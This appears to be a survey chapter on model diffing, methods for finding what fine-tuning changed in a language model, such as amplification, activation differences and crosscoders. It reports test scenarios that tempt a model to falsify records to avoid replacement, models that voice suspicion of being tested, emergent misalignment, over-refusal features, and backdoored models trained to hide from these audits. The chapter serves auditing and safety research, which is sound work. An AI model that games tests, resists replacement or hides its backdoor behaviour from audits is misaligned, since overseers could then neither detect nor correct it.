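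Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an earlier snapshot of the same model and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The tests used invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. The finished Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either of the others to remark that it was being tested. Amplification made such remarks more frequent still, and they often came earlier in the answer. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 treated the situation as real, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario "appears designed to pressure me".

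Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may represent a scenario as a test even when it doesn't say so. The logits show that training made such remarks more likely, but the model could also have learned a general habit of voicing suspicion without recognizing the particular test. The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began by offering a "reality check" when a user had the facts wrong. Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and takes it as a warning of what too much of that training could do. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), also compares snapshots under the name of model diffing, but it uses features inside the model instead of logits.

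### Why strong amplification produces nonsense

Amplification increases a token's weight according to how much training raised its probability, even if the token is still implausible. Suppose training raised "cake" tenfold, from one in ten million to one in a million, and raised a meaningless fragment a hundredfold, from one in a billion to one in ten million. "Cake" reaches a weight of 0.1 at α = 5. The fragment reaches that weight at α = 3, when the weight of "cake" is only 0.001. By α = 5 the fragment's weight is 1,000, and the model writes gibberish. This can happen at any position, and each bad token becomes part of the text that both models use to predict the next one. A behaviour that exists only among very unlikely tokens may therefore never appear in readable text. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

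The obvious fix is a cutoff that allows only tokens with at least, say, a tenth of the top token's probability in the fine-tuned model. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They graded how many specific facts they could recover on a scale from 1 to 5. For a small Gemma model without a cutoff, the score fell from 4.13 at a strength of 0.5 to 2.78 at a strength of 10. With the cutoff at a tenth, it stayed above 4 throughout. But in the much larger Qwen3 32B, a cutoff at half the top probability reduced the score to between 1.00 and 1.87, because it removed the tokens that carried the facts. That model scored highest, at 4.36, with no cutoff and a strength of 2.

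A cutoff keeps the text coherent by excluding low-probability words, so Brzozowski and colleagues also try to make the learned content more probable. They drop the chat format and have the model write from an empty prompt or continue a single word such as "The" or "In". So many continuations are plausible at that point that fine-tuning can easily change which one the model produces. A language model then described the training based on 50 such texts per model. In 16 of 20 cases, the description averaged a score of at least 4, which requires two or more specific facts. One description, for example, included an advisory committee's fictional 12–0 vote in favour of a drug. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 and usually conveyed little more than the general topic. On the smaller models, it took 48 minutes, compared with 17 seconds for the text-based method.

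Much of the success comes from the open-ended starts. With the standard cutoff, the small Gemma model scored 3.71 without amplification and 4.31 with it. Amplification helped the larger Qwen model more, raising its score from 1.82 to 3.49.

The recovered texts also mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was not part of any false fact the training was meant to teach. The model that wrote the training documents repeatedly used her as an expert, on subjects ranging from drug approval to Roman concrete. In four of the five document sets, between a quarter and just over half of the documents name her. Her name is good evidence of where the data came from, but its frequency in the recovered texts is a poor guide to what the data contain. In the baking set, Brzozowski and colleagues found her in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the recovered texts. They suspect that a different version of the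 generating model was involved. Their search may also have missed her under other titles, since one of the baking documents that Kocher and colleagues reproduce is by a "Chef Elena Rodriguez".

### From a topic to a disposition

A list of tokens can suggest what the training was about, but not what the model learned to do. "Chocolate" could be on the list for a model that adds chocolate to every recipe, one that warns people against it, or one that knows a lot about it. Training on good medical advice and training on bad medical advice would probably both raise the probabilities of "patient" and "dose", yet the difference between those two models matters most for safety. Amplified text is more informative because it consists of sentences, but it comes from a model that nobody uses, so an auditor would still have to confirm the behaviour in the real model.

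Both methods also require the two models to share a tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise their predictions can't be subtracted token by token. This is rarely a problem when comparing a model before and after post-training, but it can rule out comparisons between different model families.

Getting access to both models' probabilities is the bigger obstacle. Diff Mining works as well with log-probabilities as with logits, because both rank the differences in the same order within any one context. But companies that provide log-probabilities often return them only for the few most probable tokens, and a word with a probability of 19 in a million will not be among the top five. The company would also have to offer the base model, which many never release. Outsiders can therefore use these methods mostly on models with public weights, whose activations they can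 also examine.

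## Average differences in activations after narrow fine-tuning

Anyone who has both models' weights can also record their activations on the same text and subtract one from the other. The difference for a single text is hard to use because it is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, many of which depend on what the text is about. The Activation Difference Lens, the method of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, therefore averages the differences over thousands of texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. Suppose the differences on three web texts are (1.2, 0.8), (0.9, −0.7) and (0.9, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0), because the first coordinate rose on all three texts while the changes in the second cancel out. The average picks out a constant shift that fine-tuning added to the activations whatever the model was reading.

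Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 texts from a general web corpus and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. They averaged each position separately:

δ̄ⱼ = average over all texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)], for j = 1 to 5

This reduces the comparison to five vectors. So few tokens contain very little text, so if these vectors relate to cakes, the text is very unlikely to be the reason. Using the first five positions is convenient but not essential. When Minder and colleagues extended the measurement to 128 tokens, later positions still carried some information about the fine-tuning, though generally less.

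### Turning a vector into words

The oldest of the three tools that Minder and colleagues use to read these vectors is the logit lens, which comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist. It treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the last activation and scores every token against it:

score of a token = u · norm(δ̄)

Here u is the token's output vector and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its output step. If the average is (1, 0) and we leave out the rescaling, a token with the output vector (2, 1) scores 2 and a token with the output vector (0.1, 3) scores 0.1. The reading is the set of highest-scoring tokens.

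The logit lens skips all the layers between the middle and the end. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that a middle layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the later layers, and only the last layers have to line up with the output vectors. They cite earlier work in which the logit lens was unreliable in early layers and failed entirely on some models. A newer version, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the skipped layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues combined it with the Activation Difference Lens, which improved the readings for some of their backdoored models but not others.

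Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the skipped layers instead of approximating them. The fine-tuned model receives a prompt that repeats each item, as in "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a lone question mark. Patchscope then replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with λδ̄, the average difference multiplied by a factor λ, and the model predicts the next token. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to predict a word that the inserted vector represents.

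Minder and colleagues found that the example words influenced the results, so they used three different sets and kept only tokens that ranked among the top 16,384 with every set. They also tried 30 values of λ and used GPT-5 mini to select the one that produced the largest group of related tokens. This step favours lists that look meaningful, so such a list is weak evidence until we know what the same tool produces from vectors unrelated to the training.

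The third tool, steering, adds αδ̄ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token position while the model writes, which exaggerates the shift. Minder and colleagues set the strength α by searching for the highest value at which another language model still judges at least eight out of ten answers to be coherent. They steered the models on 20 ordinary requests, including one for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The table shows some of the tokens and the beginning of the joke for three models.

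| Model | Training data | Some of the top Patchscope tokens | Start of the steered joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Number sequences from a cat-loving teacher | "cat", "tiger", "kitty" | "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving" |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Risky financial advice | "stocks", "options", "investments" | "Triple the risk to make returns?" |
| Gemma 3 1B | Documents with false facts about baking | "Culinary", "masterful", Korean words for "art" and "science" | "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method" |

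The first row is the most surprising, since the training data for that model contained only numbers. In the last row, steering turned the joke into the title of a baking manual, which shows that steering can reveal the format of the training data as well as its subject. The lists also contain tokens that are hard to explain. For the baking model, "Culinary" had a probability of 52%, but the Korean word for "you" came second with 40%.

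Other tools describe a vector in sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies one such tool to secret-word models, and the descriptions include the secret word for most of these models. In these models, the informative differences are at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as "assistant" in the system prompt.

### Tests on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six were secret-word models, and one was the cat model.

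GPT-5 mini received a description of each organism's training and judged which of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to it. A token counted only if it passed in three separate runs. At the most informative of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the type of organism and the model. As a baseline, Minder and colleagues applied the same procedure to each model's average activation without subtracting anything, and found far fewer relevant tokens.

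One exception shows why the baseline is needed. For a Gemma model trained on false facts about code comments, Patchscope produced many coding words at the first position, but it also produced them from the base model's activations, so they did not come from the training. Minder and colleagues left this model out of their averages.

The percentages also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted fewer tokens than GPT-5 mini, and the three judges agreed only moderately (0.65, where 1 is perfect). But the difference vectors produced many more relevant tokens than the baselines with every judge, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

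A more practical test is whether an investigator can work out from this evidence what the model was fine-tuned on. Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the token lists and a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. GPT-5 could also ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. A second agent got no activation evidence, only the unsteered answers, but could ask more questions. Another model graded each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5, and the grades were averaged over five runs.

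| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation evidence | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation evidence | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2, the agent only has to name the rough topic for the false-fact models, or the field of the advice for the misaligned ones, even if it misses that the advice is bad. A 4 requires, for example, about a quarter of the implanted facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly. The method therefore reveals the subject of narrow training very reliably but the details much less often. The agent's description of the baking model in the table above received a 3 because it correctly identified technical culinary instruction but missed most of the facts.

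The ratio of 30 to 1 for high grades is only a rough estimate, because the 1 per cent figure represents one or two successes. That figure may be a share of individual runs, since 1 per cent of 33 models isn't a whole number.

The chat-only agent did very well on the secret-word models, which give hints about a word in ordinary conversation, so the agent soon notices the game. With the false-fact models, it would have to bring up cakes or Roman concrete by chance. In almost all cases, it failed to reach a grade of 4 or more.

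However, the amplified, open-ended texts of Brzozowski and colleagues, described in the previous section, are also behavioural evidence, and they recovered specific facts from similar models more often than the Activation Difference Lens did. So the experiment shows that activation evidence is far better than a conversation with the model, but not that finding this information requires looking inside it. It makes sense that a model's outputs can reveal a constant shift in its middle layers, since later layers can easily carry the shift through to the token probabilities. When Minder and colleagues tested several depths, the share of relevant tokens rose towards the last layer, where the difference in activations is closest to a difference in logits. Steering worked best from the middle layer.

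The choice of agent made little difference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5. A weaker version of GPT-5 without written reasoning still reached a grade of at least 2 on 97% of the models in a single run with five questions. Its chat-only counterpart reached that grade on 12% with fifty questions, so reading these traces takes much less skill than thinking of the right questions.

### A test of the overfitting explanation

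Minder and colleagues suspect that a form of overfitting causes a model trained on baking documents to carry a baking-related shift into a football report. All the training documents share one subject, so the model can predict them slightly better by behaving as if every text were about baking. This would be a mistake on a football report, but the training data contain no football reports to correct it.

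If this is right, removing the shift should make the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. Minder and colleagues removed it by replacing the part of each middle-layer activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the base model:

h̃ = P h(base) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

Multiplying a vector by P keeps only the part that lies along δ̄, and multiplying it by I − P keeps everything else. To see this in two dimensions, let δ̄ be (1, 1). Then P turns any vector (x, y) into ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2). Suppose that on some text the base model's activation is (2, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (5, 1):

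- The base model's part along δ̄ is (1, 1).
- The fine-tuned model's part along δ̄ is (3, 3), which leaves (2, −2) for the rest.
- The new activation is (1, 1) + (2, −2) = (3, −1).

The two models differed by (3, 1) on this text before the replacement and differ by (1, −1) after it. The replacement removed (2, 2), the part of the difference along δ̄, and left the rest of what fine-tuning changed.

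Minder and colleagues made this replacement at every position and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions. They tested three small models, each fine-tuned separately on three sets of false facts.

Replacing part of one model's activations with another's could do damage whatever the direction, so the experiment also needed a baseline. For this, Minder and colleagues used the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat data, and repeated this 64 times. Such a direction probably matters to the model, since the model produced both activations. The later layers may barely respond to a randomly drawn direction, in which case the replacement would look harmless.

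In all three models, removing the shift raised the loss on the training documents much more than the baseline replacements did. In Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, removing it also lowered the loss on general web text. Both results fit the overfitting explanation.

Gemma 3 1B was the exception. Its loss on general text rose slightly, but the baseline replacements raised it by about as much. Fine-tuning had probably moved Gemma's activations so far from the base model's that inserting base-model values along almost any direction was disruptive, which would hide any benefit from removing the shift. Gemma's result on general text is therefore not evidence for or against the explanation.

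This is causal evidence that the shift helps the model predict documents about baking. It doesn't show that the shift makes the model recommend frozen butter when someone asks for a recipe, because Minder and colleagues didn't measure answers to questions after the replacement. The false beliefs could be stored elsewhere in the model and remain after the shift is replaced.

Blocking the shift during training was harder than removing it afterwards. Minder and colleagues retrained the three models while subtracting everything along the five average vectors from the middle-layer activations at each step. The new models still had a substantial readable trace, so training must have produced it in other ways. The trace was slightly stronger when all the weights were trainable, so it isn't a side effect of LoRA adapters. In one fully fine-tuned Gemma model, it was so strong that relevant words could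 be read from the average activation itself, without subtracting the base model's activations.

### Mixing in unrelated text

The overfitting explanation also predicts that adding general text to the training data should weaken the trace, because treating everything as a baking document would then increase the training loss. Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts.

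Mixing even 4,000 web texts into the fine-tuning data, a ratio of 1:0.1, weakened the trace considerably. At 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At 1:2, steered text was hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered text, although Patchscope still found a few relevant tokens in Qwen3 1.7B. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on similar mixtures, and it was more robust.

Minder and colleagues checked whether the models had still learned the false facts by combining a multiple-choice test with two tests of which version of the facts a model accepts. The Llama model's trace had already fallen to the baseline at a ratio of 1:0.1, but the model had also learned the facts less well. This loss of learning was much smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the models' belief in the false facts.

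Mixing does not remove the shift completely. In the 1:2 models, removing the remaining shift still raised the loss on the synthetic documents, by roughly half as much as in the unmixed models. However, the tools could no longer extract information from the shift that an investigator could use.

For emergent misalignment, mixing ordinary chat into the training data had more clearly different effects on the trace and the behaviour. Minder and colleagues did this with harmful financial, medical and sports advice. The trace weakened, though agents using it still did better than the chat-only agent that could ask fifty questions. But the models remained misaligned, and the subject of the advice affected how misaligned they were far more than the mixing did. Financial advice caused the most misalignment and medical advice the least. A developer who mixed in chat this way would get a model that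 behaves almost as badly as one trained without it and is harder to recognise from its activations.

Later experiments make mixing look less dependable. Szablewski and colleagues compared small models trained with and without unrelated data mixed in at a 1:1 ratio, again matched for how often they showed the quirk. They read most of these models with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. Mixed models tended to be harder to read with the logit lens, but many of the results were too close to noise to use.

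The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier experiment, some of the weakening came with weaker learning, at least in Llama, and Szablewski and colleagues designed their comparison to exclude that. Their main tool was also different, an oracle, which may pick up information that doesn't show in a list of top tokens. Still, adding unrelated data doesn't guarantee that a model organism will be hard to read.

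Mixing in general chat data can also leave its own traces. When Wang and colleagues added such data to the training of models with medical biases, the models' written reasoning took on its style. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The researchers advise against adding chat data by default, partly because their models' activations had almost no readable trace even without it.

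### Broader training

Most real post-training covers thousands of subjects and tasks, so the overfitting explanation predicts little or no constant shift towards any one of them. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither the token lists nor the steered text differed clearly from the baselines, except at one position in Qwen, where the judge accepted seven Chinese phrases with meanings such as "on the basis of" and "under the condition". It is hard to tell whether these phrases reflect the training, because the training data for these models isn't public and the judge had only a general description of chat training.

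That description is also a limitation, because it is easy to decide whether "Culinary" fits a dataset about cakes, but much harder to decide which words would fit training in following instructions, being polite and refusing dangerous requests. Chat training changes a model a great deal, and the result shows only that the change isn't a constant shift towards recognisable subject words. It doesn't show that the average activations stayed the same.

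Models adapted to a broad field fall between these extremes. Minder and colleagues examined three versions of a Qwen model that can process images, one trained on questions about medical images, one on food and one on satellite pictures. The token lists showed almost nothing, and steering had a small effect. But an agent that had this evidence and asked no questions did better than an agent that could only chat with the model and was allowed fifty questions.

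The agent did worse when it was allowed five questions. Agents often had the right idea at first, but they could send only text, so they described pictures in words and asked both models to describe them back. The two models answered alike, and the agents lost track of their original idea. It would have worked to send the simpler request "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, because the base model usually refuses, while the fine-tuned one often describes the sort of picture it saw in training. The activation evidence supported the right idea here, and the agent failed when testing the models' behaviour.

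Narrow fine-tuning can be detected even when a model is compared with a version from before its broad training. Minder and colleagues took chat models that had been further trained on false facts and compared them with the original pretrained models, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The trace was weaker than in a comparison with the chat models before the further training, but the agents' grades were not significantly different. The researchers relate this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before.

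This is convenient for an auditor who has only the pretrained model. It also means that one small, late stage of training can dominate the average difference, and that the rest of post-training may leave no readable mark on it. In this experiment, we know that the baking documents came last because Minder and colleagues put them there, but with a model of unknown history, an auditor couldn't tell from a list of baking words which stage of training they came from.

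### When there is no readable trace

A blank result from the Activation Difference Lens is good evidence that nobody recently trained the model on a large amount of text about a single subject with no other data mixed in, but the model may still have changed in some other important way. The misaligned models trained on mixed data are one example, and there are stronger ones.

Wang and colleagues converted the Patchscope reading into a score, where 1 means that the decoded tokens reveal no more about the training than an unchanged model's tokens do. Models trained on synthetic documents about cake baking scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The models that Wang and colleagues trained themselves had learned a bias in answering medical questions, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis more often when the patient is a woman. Every version trained without added chat data scored at least 0.989, although all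 the versions they counted had passed a test for the bias.

The training data probably explain this. The models learned only to select an answer option, and a quarter of the examples lacked the triggering detail and had the ordinary answer as the correct one. A constant shift would have helped little with selecting an option and could have hurt performance on the examples without the detail.

Someone can also train a model to hide a behaviour from these methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues built models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. One model gives a fixed reply, for example, and another works a certain topic into its answers. During training, they added a penalty whenever the model moved away from the base model on inputs without the trigger. The words associated with the backdoor then ranked far lower in the lists from both the Activation Difference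 Lens and Diff Mining. Both methods run the models on ordinary text, where such a model has learned to act like its base model.

Averaging loses changes that depend on context, even when nobody has tried to hide them. If fine-tuning moves an activation by +1 on formal text and −1 on casual text, the average difference over equal amounts of both is zero. Crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, are one way to look for such changes.

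Positive results also need caution. Like the token lists from Diff Mining, these readings show a topic more readily than a disposition. When agents were allowed no questions, they noticed that something was wrong with the training data or the model's behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each of their backdoors, using the same prompts with normal answers. For one backdoor, refusal words in the token lists looked like a detection when the only comparison was with the base model, but the control showed that they weren't.

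### Narrow models as stand-ins

Minder and colleagues present their results partly as a warning. If the usual way of making a model organism also leaves traces of the training subject in the activations for every text, a tool can succeed by detecting those traces, and its success is weak evidence about ordinary post-training. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour. They also caution that narrow training may have other, undiscovered side effects.

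Szablewski and colleagues suspect that these organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. They trained new models on existing organisms' ordinary-sounding answers instead of the brochure-like documents, using a different model family so that subliminal learning couldn't explain the result. The new models showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it in 16.3% of cases on average, compared with 41.1% for organisms trained directly.

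This warning applies less where real training is also narrow. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, had already urged care in extrapolating from narrow fine-tuning, but they also note that the post-training of leading models is itself probably much narrower than pretraining. Some companies also deploy models trained on narrow data, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers train models on their own examples. A narrowly trained model organism resembles such models fairly closely.

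## Splitting activation differences into features

Chat training changes a model's behavior in many ways, such as teaching it to refuse some requests, correct false claims and keep to a requested length, and most of these changes matter for only a few texts. Averaging the activation differences across texts shrinks a change that appears on one text in a thousand to a thousandth of its size and mixes it with hundreds of others, so the resulting vector may not resemble any of them. To see the changes separately, researchers split each activation into features before comparing the models.

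### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, its dictionary. Given an activation h, it computes a strength fⱼ for every feature j and a reconstruction ĥ:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + cⱼ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vector eⱼ detects the feature, and the decoder vector dⱼ is the direction the feature contributes. The number cⱼ and the vector b are learned offsets. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most strengths at zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates, because a model can represent more concepts than coordinates if only a few concepts occur at a time. A person or a language model names the features after training, usually by reading the texts on which each feature is most active.

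A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, does this for two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength for each feature, but each feature has two decoder vectors, one per model:

ĥ(base) = b(base) + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

ĥ(chat) = b(chat) + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

The original version minimises this loss:

‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

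The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is a sparsity penalty, known as L1, which charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths (norms) of its two vectors. If only the chat model uses a feature, its base vector adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. The relative norm R turns this into a label:

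R = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

A feature whose norm is 2 in both models has an R of 0.5. If its norm is 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, R is 0.975. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call features with R above 0.9 chat-only, those below 0.1 base-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared.

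### How a shared feature can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can cause a concept to be labeled chat-only even though the base model also has it.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that on some text a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs these contributions as p and q, the relevant part of its loss is

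(1 − p)² + (0.15 − q)² + λ(p + q)

With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at p = 0.8 and q = 0. Including the concept in the base reconstruction would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error, so the base vector is zero and R is 1, even though the base model has the concept at 15% strength.

The other fault, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. One shared feature that contributes 1 to each model adds 2λ to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add the same amount, λ + λ. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in the same direction.

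To detect these faults, they find the multiple of a feature's chat vector that best fits the base model's activations over many texts, then divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. To tell which fault occurred, they compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and for its error, the part it missed. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates a decoupled concept, and a high ratio for the error indicates a shrunken one.

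To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a base vector to zero. Splitting one concept into two features now uses two of the limited places in the batch instead of one.

### What chat training added to Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, many more than the BatchTopK crosscoder. Most of these 3,176 failed the check, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. The researchers also compared the 3,176 features with the highest R from each crosscoder, and the BatchTopK set contained more that were specific to the chat model at every threshold.

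They also tested whether these features affect what the chat model writes. They added the chat vectors of selected features to the base model's activation, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. Near the start of an answer, where the two models differ most, the half of the BatchTopK features with higher R closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with higher R did no better than the rest.

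Even a repaired crosscoder captures only part of the change. All its features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct.

The features that passed the check are much more specific than anything the Activation Difference Lens found in chat models. One is active on personal questions to the model, with a strength of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Another responds when the user states something false. Several refusal features have different triggers. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, while another has a strength of 47.9 on a message expressing dislike of French people and 0 on a question about building a bomb. Others respond to jokes,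 requests for a summary or the requested length of an answer. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

Chat training didn't necessarily create these features. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. For example, the base model might have a direction for talking about one's own feelings that is active in diaries, and chat training might make it active on questions to an assistant. On those questions the direction is active only in the chat model, so the crosscoder may classify it as chat-only even though the base model already had it.

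### A crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and a crosscoder reduces its error most by using them for what the two models have in common. A small shift towards cakes may not get a feature at all. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the BatchTopK crosscoder's loss that measures how well the features predict the activation difference δ:

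‖δ − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ(fine-tuned) − dⱼ(base))‖²

The sum covers only 80% of the dictionary, because the remaining 20% is reserved for what the models share and can't contribute to this prediction. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers, because the effects of fine-tuning should be stronger in text that the fine-tuned model wrote.

They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one secret-word model and one that had learned to like cats from number sequences. For each, they took the three difference features most specific to the fine-tuned model and used them to steer both models on open questions such as "What's on your mind?". They also read the texts on which each feature was most active.

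Adding the cake feature to the base model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false claim it had previously denied. In the misaligned models, one feature raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers. Adding another made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. An average activation difference would have combined these effects. The cat feature was less specific, since adding it to the base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

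Kassem and colleagues count a method as successful on a model if at least one of its features passes these tests. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder that also reserves features for what the models share but lacks the new loss term succeeded on six. The paper reports four successes for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders, although it lists five for one of them. By default, the crosscoders' training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor would rarely have. Leaving it out made little difference in the two cases the researchers tried.

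To check for false discoveries, they also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and no feature stood out as specific to either. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary data would be more informative.

Delta-Crosscoder was no better than the Activation Difference Lens at revealing what a model had been trained on. GPT-5.2 had to infer the training from a feature's top texts and two steered answers. Delta-Crosscoder's grades were close to the best published grades for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, equal on the secret word, and lower on the cat model. Kassem and colleagues took the published grades from the earlier paper and did not rerun the method. They count it as an advantage that Delta-Crosscoder needs no agent to question the model,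 but agents using the Activation Difference Lens also usually found the rough topic without asking questions. A simple average of activation differences therefore seems to find the topic of narrow training about as well as a crosscoder trained on 200 million tokens. The crosscoder is more useful when the training changed several things at once.

### Other dictionaries

One can also train a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences. The equations stay the same, with δ in place of h. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million parameters. The crosscoder takes in 1,920 numbers at each token position, 960 from each model, while the difference autoencoder takes in only the 960 differences. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out in the subtraction, so the autoencoder doesn't have to reconstruct it.

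In a two-week project, Jacob and Santiago trained such an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". They tested it on a hybrid that used the base model's weights up to the middle layer and the chat model's after it. In a greeting that offered help with "any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and adding the feature reduced this to 2%. Subtracting another feature stopped the chat model from playing characters, and adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it had refused. They describe these findings as preliminary.

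Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2024, starts with an autoencoder trained on the base model. It continues training that autoencoder on the fine-tuned model and looks for the features whose directions rotated the most. Each feature can be matched to its earlier version, so the method can show changes in existing features.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 9B's chat version with a copy further trained by SimPO, a form of preference training. The paper sorted the features that differed into categories and reported increases of 151.7% for instruction-following and 32.8% for safety, and a decrease of 68.5% for managing hallucinations. These figures depend on how someone named and grouped the features, and the 68.5% decrease doesn't measure how much more often the model makes things up.

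Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into features shared by both models and features exclusive to each. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The feature appeared in all five repetitions of the experiment, and suppressing it allowed Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In a comparison with a DeepSeek model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and amplifying it made the model treat a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as copyrighted. One comparison can produce thousands of features, but only a few may matter for safety. Anthropic also notes that the method doesn't determine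 whether developers trained a behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data.

### Persona features in emergent misalignment

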